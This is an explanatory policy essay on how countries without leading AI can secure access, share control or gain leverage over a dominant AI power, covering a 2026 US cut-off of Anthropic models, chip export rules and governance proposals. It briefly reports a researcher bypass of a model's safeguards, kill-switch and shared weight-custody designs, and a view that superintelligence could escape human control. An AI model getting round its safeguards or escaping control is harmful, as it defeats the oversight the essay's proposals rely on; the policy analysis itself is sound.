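|---|---|---|
| Remote use of a model | Order the company to close accounts | Within hours |
| A model in a local data centre on foreign chips | Refuse repairs, updates and new chips | Over months or years |
| Downloaded model weights | Withhold newer models and the chips to run them | Over years, as the model becomes outdated |
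| Trained people | Attract them with jobs and visas | Over years, and some would stay |
| Money already paid | Freeze whatever the recipient keeps in the leader's banks | Within a day for deposits, never for money already spent |

Money is hard to rank because how easily it can be revoked depends on where the recipient keeps it. Western governments could freeze the reserves Russia held with them, but no government can freeze money that a recipient has already spent on a clinic.

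A local data centre can also depend on the leading state's permission. In May 2026, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued guidance on advanced chips for companies with parents in China and other restricted countries (BIS, 2026). Data-centre operators could keep using the chips they had, but only "until further notice", a phrase quoted by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Access would be even easier to withdraw if the chips needed regular software updates to keep working, as flexHEGs might, because whoever approved the updates could shut down the data centre by not approving the next one.

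### The cut-off of June 2026

The clearest test so far involved Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected organisations because it was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that Anthropic extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries around the start of June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two newer versions of the same underlying model. It limited Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners and sold Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, to the public.

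At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order requiring a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

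The government said it was concerned about cyberattacks. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. An administration official said that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences (Axios, *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*). David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable to general release (InfoQ, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) also quotes him as saying that such orders do not need the interagency review that licences normally go through.

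Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people on these grounds would set a standard that, if applied across the industry, would halt new releases. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company later tested eight other models, and all eight could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. If that is right, the order did little to keep this technique from attackers, though officials may have worried more about what the next bypass would reveal.

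The US government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure regained access first. The same day, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and "global partners who need them".

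Lutnick withdrew the controls on Anthropic on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. But on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for its foreign Mythos partners and some American ones. Quartz (2026) reported that the strongest GPT-5.6 model went on general release on 9 July, after the administration approved it.

To settle the dispute, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models, as well as staff and computing power for joint research. The fifteen partner countries had lost access because of this dispute between an American company and its government. They had no part in the negotiations and could not have ended the dispute through concessions of their own.

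### The reaction of allies

Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that other parties could unplug the infrastructure under their control. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports both reactions, along with a German proposal for the European Union to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Nine days before the order, the European Commission had proposed a law meant to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. The Commission had not yet confirmed how to finance the wider plan.

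Many Europeans called the order a "kill switch". IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, rejects the term because customers lost only Anthropic's two most capable models. The immediate damage was probably small, since Fable 5 had been on sale for three days and few hospitals can have depended on it. Losing a model after two years of use would be much more serious.

The legal surprise was larger, because BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely did not normally count as exporting it, and industry relied on that advice. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the three opinions were still on the bureau's website when the order treated remote access as an export. A foreign government that studied American law carefully on 11 June would therefore have had good reason to think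 its access was safe. An American customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers.

The order also harmed the United States, because Americans lost the models too. That probably helped to shorten it. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to work out which of their users were foreign nationals. If AI companies learn to separate foreigners from Americans reliably, the government could cut off foreigners alone. The next cut-off would then harm the United States less and be easier to prolong.

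### Chips in other people's data centres

On 19 November 2026 the American government tightened its control over chips abroad. Chinese companies had been avoiding import restrictions by renting American chips in third countries. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China, Russia and about twenty other places. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is less than 1 percent of the estimated capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger.

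The rule can also apply to chips that a foreign company already owns. If a data centre later starts selling that much computing power to a Chinese company, its owner needs American permission, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, or they risk restrictions on future exports to them. A Malaysian company that owns its chips outright may therefore still not be free to choose its customers. The American government can block further chip sales to the company, so it doesn't need to be able to switch off the chips already there.

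Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) stresses that the new rule does not ban American chips from data centres in allied countries. The rule also repeals a 2025 rule, never enforced, that would have sorted countries into tiers and controlled exports of the most advanced model weights. But new shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences unless the recipient is an American company that meets reporting requirements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. The Emirates had already accepted limits on cooperation with China in return for American technology.

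### Safer to give, riskier to rely on

A leading state has good reason to prefer benefits it can revoke. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a recipient will misuse a model. The misuse would do 100 units of damage if nobody could stop it, but only 5 if the supplier could close the recipient's account within a day. The expected damage is then 10 units if the state shares downloadable weights and 0.5 if it provides remote access. A state that gained 3 units from sharing would therefore offer remote access but not release the weights.

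The recipient's problem is how much it would lose in a cut-off. Let $A$ be the value of access to the leader's best models, $F$ the value of the best fallback, and $S$ the cost of switching. The loss is

$$L = A - F + S$$

This is also the most the leader could demand in return for not cutting the recipient off. If access is worth 10, the fallback 7 and switching costs 1, the recipient would give up as much as 4 to keep its access. Suppose the leader's models then improve until access is worth 30, while the fallback improves only to 9. The recipient would now give up as much as 22, so the leader has more than five times as much power over it even though its fallback is better.

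The leading state may never have to make a threat, because a government that fears losing access might quietly drop a tax on American technology companies or avoid buying Chinese equipment. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the leading state could also favour countries that accept its conditions when it restores access.

Satellite navigation is the closest precedent. The United States deliberately made civilian GPS signals less accurate until 2000, and afterwards it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Even close allies paid to duplicate a service that the United States gave them free. The prospect of other countries building substitutes gives a leading state some reason to be a reliable supplier, at least while they can still build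 them.

Winter-Levy expects that if AI progress is fast and the best systems pull far ahead of cheap alternatives, the United States will have both the incentive and the ability to restrict access. The models would be more dangerous in the wrong hands, and customers would have no comparable alternative. A cut-off would therefore become both more likely and more damaging.

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that restrictions may eventually fail, as American controls on encryption did in the 1990s, but point out that a country could still suffer badly before then. A delay of a year or two would matter most if the leading state was about to become dominant.

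### Contracts and government assurances

Contracts are the cheapest remedy but would be the first to fail. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that customers ask for advance notice and time to switch, and that they use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries. A contract can stop a company from dropping a customer for commercial reasons, but not from obeying its own government. A second American supplier would not have helped much in June, when the US government also restricted OpenAI's newest models.

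An agreement between governments could do more. It could commit the leading state to publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult its allies before restricting one, exempt their hospitals and cyber defenders, and offer a remedy if it broke the agreement. Countries have similar arrangements for energy and military supplies. Such an agreement might have spared allies most of the disruption in June, because the government did not appear to want to harm them.

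However, like other promises, a dominant state's assurance of access would be reliable only if breaking it carried a penalty. Allies did not fully trust the United States to maintain their access to GPS, even when it needed them against other powers. A recipient could enforce the agreement only if it still had something the leader needed.

### Local copies, open weights and stockpiled chips

A copy of a model on a country's own computers would keep working even if the leading state broke its promise of access. A licensed copy of a closed American model would probably be the strongest option, but the company would have to trust its customer not to leak the weights. The company might also supply the model in a form that needs regular permission to run. The recipient could test for this by disconnecting the data centre from the outside world for a month, before any crisis.

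Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem, but mainly for copies that people already have. CEPA, a think tank, says that part of their appeal is that no country can suddenly ban their use. However, in July 2026 the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and China could stop its companies from releasing the next generation. Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries to store the weights domestically, because a download site can be closed as easily as an account.

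The best such model that they discuss is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026. British and American government researchers tested it on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. In another test, on 41 recent flaws in browser software, K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, which the best closed models did about 20 times. The researchers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have seen a smaller gap.

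How much the gap between a fallback model and the leading state's best model matters depends on the job. A model that translates medical advice well today will translate it just as well after someone else builds a better one. In cyber defence, a model has to keep up with attackers, so a fallback can become inadequate as their tools improve.

Weights are also useless without chips. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run K3, which would cost about $2 million at $30,000 each. Almost any government could afford that, but a national service would need many such sets. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic infrastructure for sensitive government work and critical services would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Poorer countries might have to share this infrastructure with their neighbours.

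A country could also stockpile more chips than it needs. If the leader's stock doubled every year, as in the collateral example, a stockpile that started at 5 percent of the leader's stock would equal about 0.16 percent of it after five years. But the same chips would become more useful as methods improved. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that trend continued and the chips still worked, after five years they could train models that would have needed about 180 times as much computing power at the start.

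The stockpile would therefore help the country meet its own needs, even as it became almost irrelevant in a contest with the leader. This assumes that new methods still reach the country. The leader could remove much of the benefit by keeping its research secret, even if the country kept all its chips.

### National frontier models or assured access

Woodward and Rogoyski think that building a national frontier model to escape dependence is unrealistic for every country except the United States and China. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, while Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer uses about 5 megawatts. The cost of training a frontier model has increased about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. At that rate, a country that spent $1 billion on one training run would have to spend about $12 billion on another two years later to keep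 up.

National projects may not bring independence. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a CNAS index in which about 70 percent of national AI projects have a foreign partner, usually an American one. A country that builds its own data centre to avoid American cloud companies will probably still use American chips.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend assured access instead. A country would negotiate guarantees of access to the best foreign models, keep a weaker model that it can run alone, and train people to test and operate both. This is good advice while the leading state still wants customers and allies, because one frontier training run could cost as much as years of these protections. If the leading state pulled very far ahead, the guarantees would depend on its goodwill, and the country would have to rely on its own model and staff. A national frontier model would also have fallen behind by then,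 and would have cost far more.

An old model may not be enough for cyber defence, but some of the best protection does not depend on AI. The AI-run attacks that Woodward and Rogoyski review mostly exploited unpatched software, default passwords and exposed services. They think a government with little money would almost certainly gain more security today by fixing these weaknesses than by training models. These repairs are useful however far ahead the leading state gets, and it cannot withdraw them.

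## Sharing control, or preventing dominance

A country can have its own chips, a stored copy of a good model and a contract for better ones, and still have no say in what the leading state does with its AI. Power-sharing would give other countries capabilities or decision rights that alter relative power, such as a copy of the strongest model or a veto over the next one. The leader would give up far more this way than by sending money, so it will want something substantial in return, most likely that a rival stop its own advanced AI programme. A rival would be foolish to do that for payments alone, since it would have no defence if the payments ended.

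### Where benefit sharing ends

A practical test of whether the leader has shared power, or only given a benefit, is whether the recipient can now do or stop something against the leader's wishes. A foreign government with a seat on a safety-testing panel has a share of power if the leader needs the panel's consent to release a model, but not if the leader can ignore the panel's advice. Giving another country the weights of a three-year-old model is mostly a benefit, while giving it the weights of the current best model shares power, because the country could use them to design weapons or speed up its own research.

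An irrevocable stake in the leader's AI companies is harder to classify as benefit sharing or power sharing. In the growth example, the leading state ends the decade producing 345 and everyone else 91. Suppose profits make up a fifth of the leader's output, and the other countries own a tenth of its companies without any votes. Their income rises by about 8 percent, and the leader's income falls from 3.8 times theirs to about 3.5 times, which is benefit sharing. If they owned half of the companies, the ratio would fall to 2.5 and they could pay for much stronger defences, so a large enough stake shares power even without votes. A small stake with votes might also share power if it let its owners block a military contract.

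The shares are "irrevocable" only under the law in force when the companies issue them. A dominant state could change that law, so the stake gives its owners lasting power only if they turn the dividends into something that state cannot reach.

### A joint project with weighted votes

The most detailed designs for sharing decisions borrow from Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how the United States gave other countries votes in a system it could have built alone. The United States wanted a Cold War propaganda victory and needed other countries to host ground stations. Forethought's follow-up, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), adapts the model to artificial general intelligence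 (AGI).

| | Intelsat, 1964 | Proposed AGI project |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 60.1% of votes, never less than 50.5% | 52% of equity |
| Other founders | The remaining votes at first | 15% of equity |
| Everyone else | At most 17% of votes for new members | 10% reserved for countries in good standing, 23% for sale |
| Ordinary decisions | The United States alone | The United States alone |
| Major decisions | The United States plus 12.5% | Two thirds of votes and two thirds of the founders |

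In Intelsat, Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5 percent of the vote, which was not enough for the United States to pass major decisions without some European support. But if members had not agreed on a budget, contract or launch after sixty days, the United States needed only 8.5 percent from other members, so it and those three allies could outvote Europe. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

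The other eight founders of the AGI project would be Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, and the project would hire one or more companies to train them. Forethought argues that allies can get most of the benefit from influence over a small number of major decisions, such as what values the AI follows and when to release it, while the United States runs the project day to day.

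Small changes to these rules could give the United States sole control over major decisions. The United States and the other founders together have 67 percent, just over two thirds, so they could outvote all other countries combined. The main protection against the United States acting alone is the requirement for the founders' separate consent, because it would need five of the other eight to agree. Forethought includes this rule in its summary but not in its draft treaty. Companies could buy some of the 23 percent but would get no votes. If companies bought all of it, or if nobody had bought any yet, only 77 percent of the equity would carry votes, and the American 52 percent would amount to 67.5 percent of the votes. Without the founders' consent rule, the United States could then make every major decision by itself, unless the treaty required two thirds of all equity.

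The project would also have physical safeguards. Half its data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder's leaders would have access to kill switches. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock the model. These measures would make it hard for the United States to take over the project just after it succeeded. They would be less useful later, once copies of the model were running in factories and armies, because the founders would have to keep control of every copy.

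Most countries would be shareholders in the project, at best. Half of the reserved 10 percent would be split equally among countries in good standing, and half by population. If nearly all countries qualified, Kenya would get about 0.07 percent. If the project made a profit equal to 10 percent of world output in the growth example and paid it all out, Kenya's income would rise by about a fifth, but its vote would be far too small to affect the project's decisions. The project would also promise not to use AI to violate the sovereignty of countries in good standing. Its members would decide which countries were in good standing, and could cut off the rest from AI-related trade.

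Allies would do better to insist on their strongest rights at the start of the AGI treaty. European governments accepted weak terms for Intelsat in 1964 because the agreement was temporary and they expected the American technological lead to shrink. It did, and the permanent agreement of 1973 capped the American vote at 40 percent. The AGI treaty would also be temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first, but by then the American lead might be much larger. Forethought accepts that the United States would have less reason to trade away later influence if its dominance were growing, and leaves open whether anyone could enforce the treaty against a member with a decisive strategic advantage (DSA).

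Intelsat's privatization in 2001 is also discouraging for poorer countries. As a public body, it had charged similar prices everywhere, so competition in rich countries brought down prices in poor ones too. After the Cold War, the United States cared much less about winning over developing countries, and rich members stopped supporting the arrangement.

### Shares for anyone who can buy them

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) suggests a less ambitious arrangement. One or more companies would develop AGI under rules set by their host government, probably the American one, and people and governments worldwide could buy shares. The companies would have stronger internal governance than usual, and the host government would make it harder for itself to seize them. Governments could also add international agreements.

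Open global investment would be much easier to start than a treaty organisation because AI companies already have shareholders. *Open global investment comparisons and critique* reports Bostrom's argument that the model is robust because it relies on property rights, which people have tested for centuries, whereas a new institution might fail in unexpected ways. Bostrom is not very confident in the model and offers it mainly for comparison with others.

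Foreign shareholders would have a claim on profits, but their control would depend on the type of shares and on the host government. In the online discussion of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, a defender of the model describes a double veto, in which a project needs the approval of both the company and the host government. A government-run project would need only the government's approval. The double veto could restrain a reckless president, but foreign countries would hold neither veto. If foreign investors tried to buy enough shares to replace the board, the host government could stop them on security grounds, as President Trump did in 2018 when he blocked Broadcom, then based in Singapore, from taking over the American chip company Qualcomm.

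The nationalisation of the Suez Canal is a reason to doubt that property rights would restrain a dominant state. In 1956 the British government owned 44 percent of the company that ran the canal, and French investors held most of the other shares. Egypt nationalised it anyway. Britain and France invaded together with Israel, but withdrew under American pressure. Egypt eventually compensated the shareholders and kept the canal. It was able to do this against two much stronger countries because the United States, which was stronger still, intervened, but nobody could intervene against a state with a DSA.

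Another objection from the same discussion is that the model would give an enormous windfall to the founders and early investors of companies that some people think are endangering everyone. The reply is that governments could tax very large gains more heavily. But the host would collect most of that tax, so it would do little for people in countries that could not afford shares. Malawi, for example, would need someone to give it a meaningful stake, while Norway could buy one through its huge national investment fund.

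### Chips that need several signatures

Chips with built-in guarantees could enforce a vote instead of just recording it. Aarne and Petrie consider giving several states a veto over training runs that go beyond any earlier model. They don't expect states to use it often. Its main purpose would be to give lagging countries leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology.

A veto protects weaker countries only if the chips block very large training runs by default. Each run then needs the signatures of all the approving states, so any one of them can stop the leader. If the chips instead allow every run until all the approving states sign a new restriction, the leader can veto the restriction.

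Approval by a supermajority would avoid giving any one state so much power. With 100 votes and a threshold of 67, it takes 34 votes to block a decision, so at most two states could each block one alone, in practice the United States and China. Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to demand this ability, because other states could otherwise pass rules aimed at them, such as one that slowed down only one country's chips.

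Smaller countries could act together as a single approver. This is probably the best offer to poorer countries in these designs, since the leader would need their consent. They would still have to agree among themselves how to vote. If a hundred countries decided by simple majority, the leader could buy the 51 cheapest votes. Requiring 80 votes would make that much more expensive, but then 21 countries could hold up a harmless project until someone paid them.

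Deadlock would be a serious problem because the chips would stop working if their rules expired before the approvers agreed on new ones. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority extend the old rules. But with only three approvers, any two could still make demands of the third by threatening to withhold an extension. The approvers could also let the chips continue everyday work, but not frontier research, after the rules expired. Hospitals could then keep using AI during a dispute, and blocking new rules would do less harm to ordinary people.

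### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The Baruch Plan of June 1946 was a much bolder American offer to share control. Its international authority would have owned or managed every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to reactors. An earlier American draft, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, had recommended spreading nuclear plants among countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would have plants of their own to respond with. The proposal to put half of an AGI project's data centres outside the United States follows a similar logic.

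Baruch added that no country should be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. This was sensible in principle, because a great power could otherwise break the rules and then block any response. But the Soviet government saw shared control as control by America and its friends, since without a veto it would have lost almost every vote. The United Nations commission that considered the plan had twelve members, and only Poland reliably sided with Moscow. When the commission voted on 30 December, ten members supported the American position, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

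The United States also tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll about two weeks after presenting the plan. The Soviet Union was building its own bomb and started its first reactor five days before the vote. Better terms might not have won Soviet agreement, since Stalin may have been determined to get the bomb whatever the Americans offered. But the terms gave him an easy reason to refuse, and the Soviet Union could risk refusing because it expected to catch up.

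China would be in a similar position in the proposed AGI project. Forethought encourages it to join, though not as a founder. Even if China bought the entire 23 percent for sale, it could not block a major decision that the founders supported. It would also have to stop frontier training outside the project, much as the Soviet Union would have had to give up its bomb programme. To make the offer credible, the founders could give China a real veto before asking it to stop training, but that would make it much harder to win support for the project in Washington.

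### Preventing dominance by threatening sabotage

All these designs assume that a leader can become enormously powerful and still be bound by votes that it once accepted. Many people think other countries should instead stop anyone from getting so far ahead. Aarne and Petrie distinguish guarantees that a strong state will respect others' sovereignty from guarantees that preserve the balance of power. The second kind requires the leader to give up more but depends much less on its future goodwill.

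*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes preserving the balance of power through the threat of sabotage. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), each great power would watch the others' AI projects and sabotage any that seemed about to make its owner dominant. It might secretly spoil a training run, or attack the data centre if that failed. Since every state would expect this, none would seek dominance. MAIM requires no treaty or trust, and the weaker side would act while it still could.

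Mazarr doubts that the threat is believable. Neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and neither would know exactly when to attack. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck might also be able to prevent the strike. The uncertainty could be very dangerous. Suppose one large AI project in fifty is a bid for dominance, and spies detect 90 percent of these bids but also raise the alarm over 10 percent of ordinary projects. Only about 15 percent of alarms would then be real, so a state that acted on every alarm would mostly attack ordinary projects.

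Security is a further difficulty because, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) points out, AI projects would need enough security to keep out terrorists, but not enough to keep out rival governments. Someone would have to maintain that balance as attackers and defenders both got better AI. A project that used fewer chips, or hid them better, could escape the threat altogether.

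Countries outside the two leading powers would benefit from MAIM if it worked, because a state that could not dominate China or the United States would not have a DSA over the rest of the world. But the strategy is also meant to stop advanced chips from spreading too freely. If a middle power started its own frontier project, both great powers might want to sabotage it. A middle power could also suffer for hosting someone else's data centre. MAIM would therefore discourage most countries from getting the capabilities to protect themselves.

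### An international halt

Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, want governments to build the laws, inspections and technology needed to halt the development and deployment of frontier AI worldwide. They call this an "off switch". Governments would later use it to impose a halt, possibly for decades, until researchers could show that it was safe to continue.

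Their argument does not depend on how a winner would treat other countries. They think that superintelligence built with current methods would probably escape human control and kill everyone, including the winner's own citizens. If so, the leading country has as much reason to stop as any other. Even governments that consider this unlikely might want an off switch as a precaution. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of losing control, misuse and war as low under a halt. They rate the risks of losing control and war as high if the United States races for control in a national project. These ratings are their own judgements.

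The main objection is that a halt would be very hard to agree on and even harder to maintain. Every improvement in chips and methods would allow a secret project to be smaller, and the reward for cheating would grow if everyone else had stopped. Barnett and Scher admit that a halt is not a complete strategy. They also see a medium risk that it could help lock in a bad political order, since whoever operated the off switch would have great power over the future of AI.

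A halt would stop the leader from pulling further ahead, but it would also preserve existing inequalities. The United States would still have far more computing power than China, and it would start again with that advantage if the halt collapsed. Poorer countries would wait longer for better AI. In the IMF study by Cerutti and colleagues, AI raised low-income countries' output by at most 2.7 percent over ten years. They would lose only part of that gain, because existing models would continue to spread. But the study did not count new medicines, and delaying those could lead to many deaths. For a poor country, a halt would still be worth these losses if a decisive strategic advantage were likely, but not if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

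Giving these countries equal votes on the off switch would improve the deal for them. If the United States and China alone could lift the halt, they might do so together when it suited them.

### A slowdown that lets others catch up

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal that slows AI down without stopping it, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project explains the deal's four principles in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast recorded in July 2026.

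First, both countries ban very rapid progress driven by AI that does its own research. Second, companies must publish how they train their models, including their safety methods, although their customers' conversations stay private. The third principle is that companies in other countries can catch up, which these two rules would allow. Fourth, if the deal breaks down, each side can destroy the computing power the other has added since the deal began.

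The last principle is necessary because delay would otherwise make a renewed race faster. If computing power doubled every year, a country that left the deal after five years would have 32 times as much as at the start. Destroying all the new chips would bring it back to the original amount. The destruction would have to be nearly complete, because if a tenth of the new chips survived, the country would still have about four times that amount.

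To make this possible without attacking each other's territory, the two powers could use kill switches or build new data centres in third countries. In one version, the United States would build in Mongolia, where China could destroy the data centres, and China would build in Canada. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that this treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient land rather than countries with their own interests. He also thinks such exposed data centres could tempt a state to strike first, or to destroy them during a false alarm.

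Plan A helps lagging countries most by reducing the lead itself. A country that can build comparable systems doesn't have to rely on the leader's promises, and published research remains available after a deal ends. But most countries would also need chips. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Introducing Plan A* explains that the United States and China would tell chip factories to supply only licensed customers, and describes the other chip-making countries as "client states kept on very short leashes". Unless the deal guaranteed chips to other countries, the two states could jointly decide who was allowed to catch up.

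The deal is also vague about who decides. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan covers monitoring and mutual destruction in detail but has no decision procedures. If the United States thought a new model was safe and China disagreed, they would need a way to settle the disagreement without destroying each other's data centres. Other countries would want a vote on that too. The plan would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain, which leaves out most of Africa and much of Latin America.

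The scenario estimates a 5 to 20 percent chance that something like Plan A happens, and Kokotajlo gives about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if it does. He compares this to Russian roulette and supports the plan only because he thinks the alternatives are worse. In the podcast, he says he now prefers that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match those rules. According to 80,000 Hours, he expects this to slow China as well, because much Chinese progress builds on American work.

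### Surviving the transition

Two groups at RAND propose strategies that avoid both threatening other countries' AI programmes and waiting for a grand deal. Mazarr calls the first Resilient Equilibrium. The United States would pledge not to attack Chinese AI, watch foreign programmes closely, and keep investing so as not to fall far behind. It would also make its data centres and essential services much harder to disable by dispersing them, adding backups and practising how to work without them. The aim is to be able to survive an attack and retaliate, as nuclear powers have been since the Cold War.

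Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a similar proposal in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to protect its AI industry and develop ways to counter new AI weapons. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster however AI develops and to leave future leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the AI race or slow it down.

Resilience is appealing because a government can start building it tomorrow without anyone's permission. A hospital that can run for a week without its computers is safer from foreign attack, criminals and accidents, and it needs this protection even if nobody ever builds superintelligence. If Mazarr is right that dangerous advances will come gradually, governments could keep adapting to them.

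If progress is sudden, resilience may fail, because a defence built against last year's weapons could be worthless against new ones. Resilience could also remove a restraint on the leader. If American data centres cannot be sabotaged, China is less tempted to attack them, which lowers the risk of war, but China also loses one of its last ways to prevent American dominance. Mazarr hopes that both sides will be resilient enough to retaliate, but that requires China to keep up, which an American strategy cannot guarantee.

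Smaller countries can gain much more from building their own resilience than from American resilience policy. Kenya can make its power grid harder to attack without needing Washington to act, and a group of neighbours can share backup systems. These measures would make them harder to coerce and give them time to look for help, but would not let them withstand a state that could defeat every nuclear power. Only a few middle powers could afford a serious military deterrent of their own.

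### Letting one leader win

Some people would prefer one responsible state to win quickly and then share what it gained. A state far ahead of everyone else could pause for months to fix a dangerous model without losing the race. It could also keep the most dangerous systems away from terrorists, and a secure monopoly might end wars between great powers. The state would also be rich enough to afford to share generously.

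Relying on a single dominant state would require its rivals to let it win. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high under an American national project, and the race could make the leader careless before it was far enough ahead to pause. Other countries would also have to judge how the winner would behave afterwards. Suppose a country's future is worth 100 in a world with several strong powers, 150 under a generous dominant state and 0 under an abusive one. That country should prefer a single winner only if the chance of lasting generosity is above 67 percent. If competition carried a 20 percent chance of a war that left the country with nothing, the threshold would fall to 53 percent.

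Even a democracy with a decent president may not offer those odds, because the generosity has to last. If each election carried a 5 percent risk of a bad leader, as in the earlier example, the chance of lasting generosity would fall below 67 percent after eight elections, or 32 years, and below 53 percent after thirteen. A country that accepted the gamble could not reverse its decision later.

A leader that meant to share could improve these odds by handing over money, technology and votes before it won. That would reduce its lead, and it might not win at all. If it insisted on winning first, other countries could not tell it from a leader that never meant to share.

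## Bargaining power of countries without leading AI

A leading state has more reason to accept binding limits or share its technology when refusing would hurt it more. Other countries therefore need something the leader wants, and they must still have it years later, when the leader might prefer to break the agreement. A nuclear-armed rival can threaten preventive war, but most countries have to bargain with what they can supply or withhold, such as chipmaking machines, electricity or access to their customers.

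A recipient's loss in a cut-off sets the most that the leader can demand from it, and the same reasoning works in the other direction. Suppose only one country makes some product. Let $v$ be the leader's loss in each year without it, $T$ the number of years the leader needs to build a substitute, and $K$ the cost to the leader of forcing the country to resume supply. The most the country can demand is roughly

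$$B = \min(vT,\ K)$$

If the leader loses 10 a year without the country's product and needs eight years to replace it, the country can demand up to 80. But if the leader could force the country to give in with tariffs that cost the leader 15, the country can demand only 15. AI could reduce both the replacement time $T$ and the cost of coercion $K$, because automated engineers would build substitutes faster and a stronger economy or army would let the leader apply pressure with smaller losses. For a state with a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), $K$ is close to zero almost by definition. Leverage is therefore useful mainly before a state gains a DSA, and countries would lose some kinds of leverage much earlier than others.

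### The Carnegie scenarios

Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment argue that a middle power's best strategy depends on two variables. One is the speed of progress at the frontier. The other, which they call the "frontier premium", is how much better the leading systems are than open models and other low-cost substitutes. Combining the two gives four scenarios:

| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
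|---|---|---|
| Slower progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

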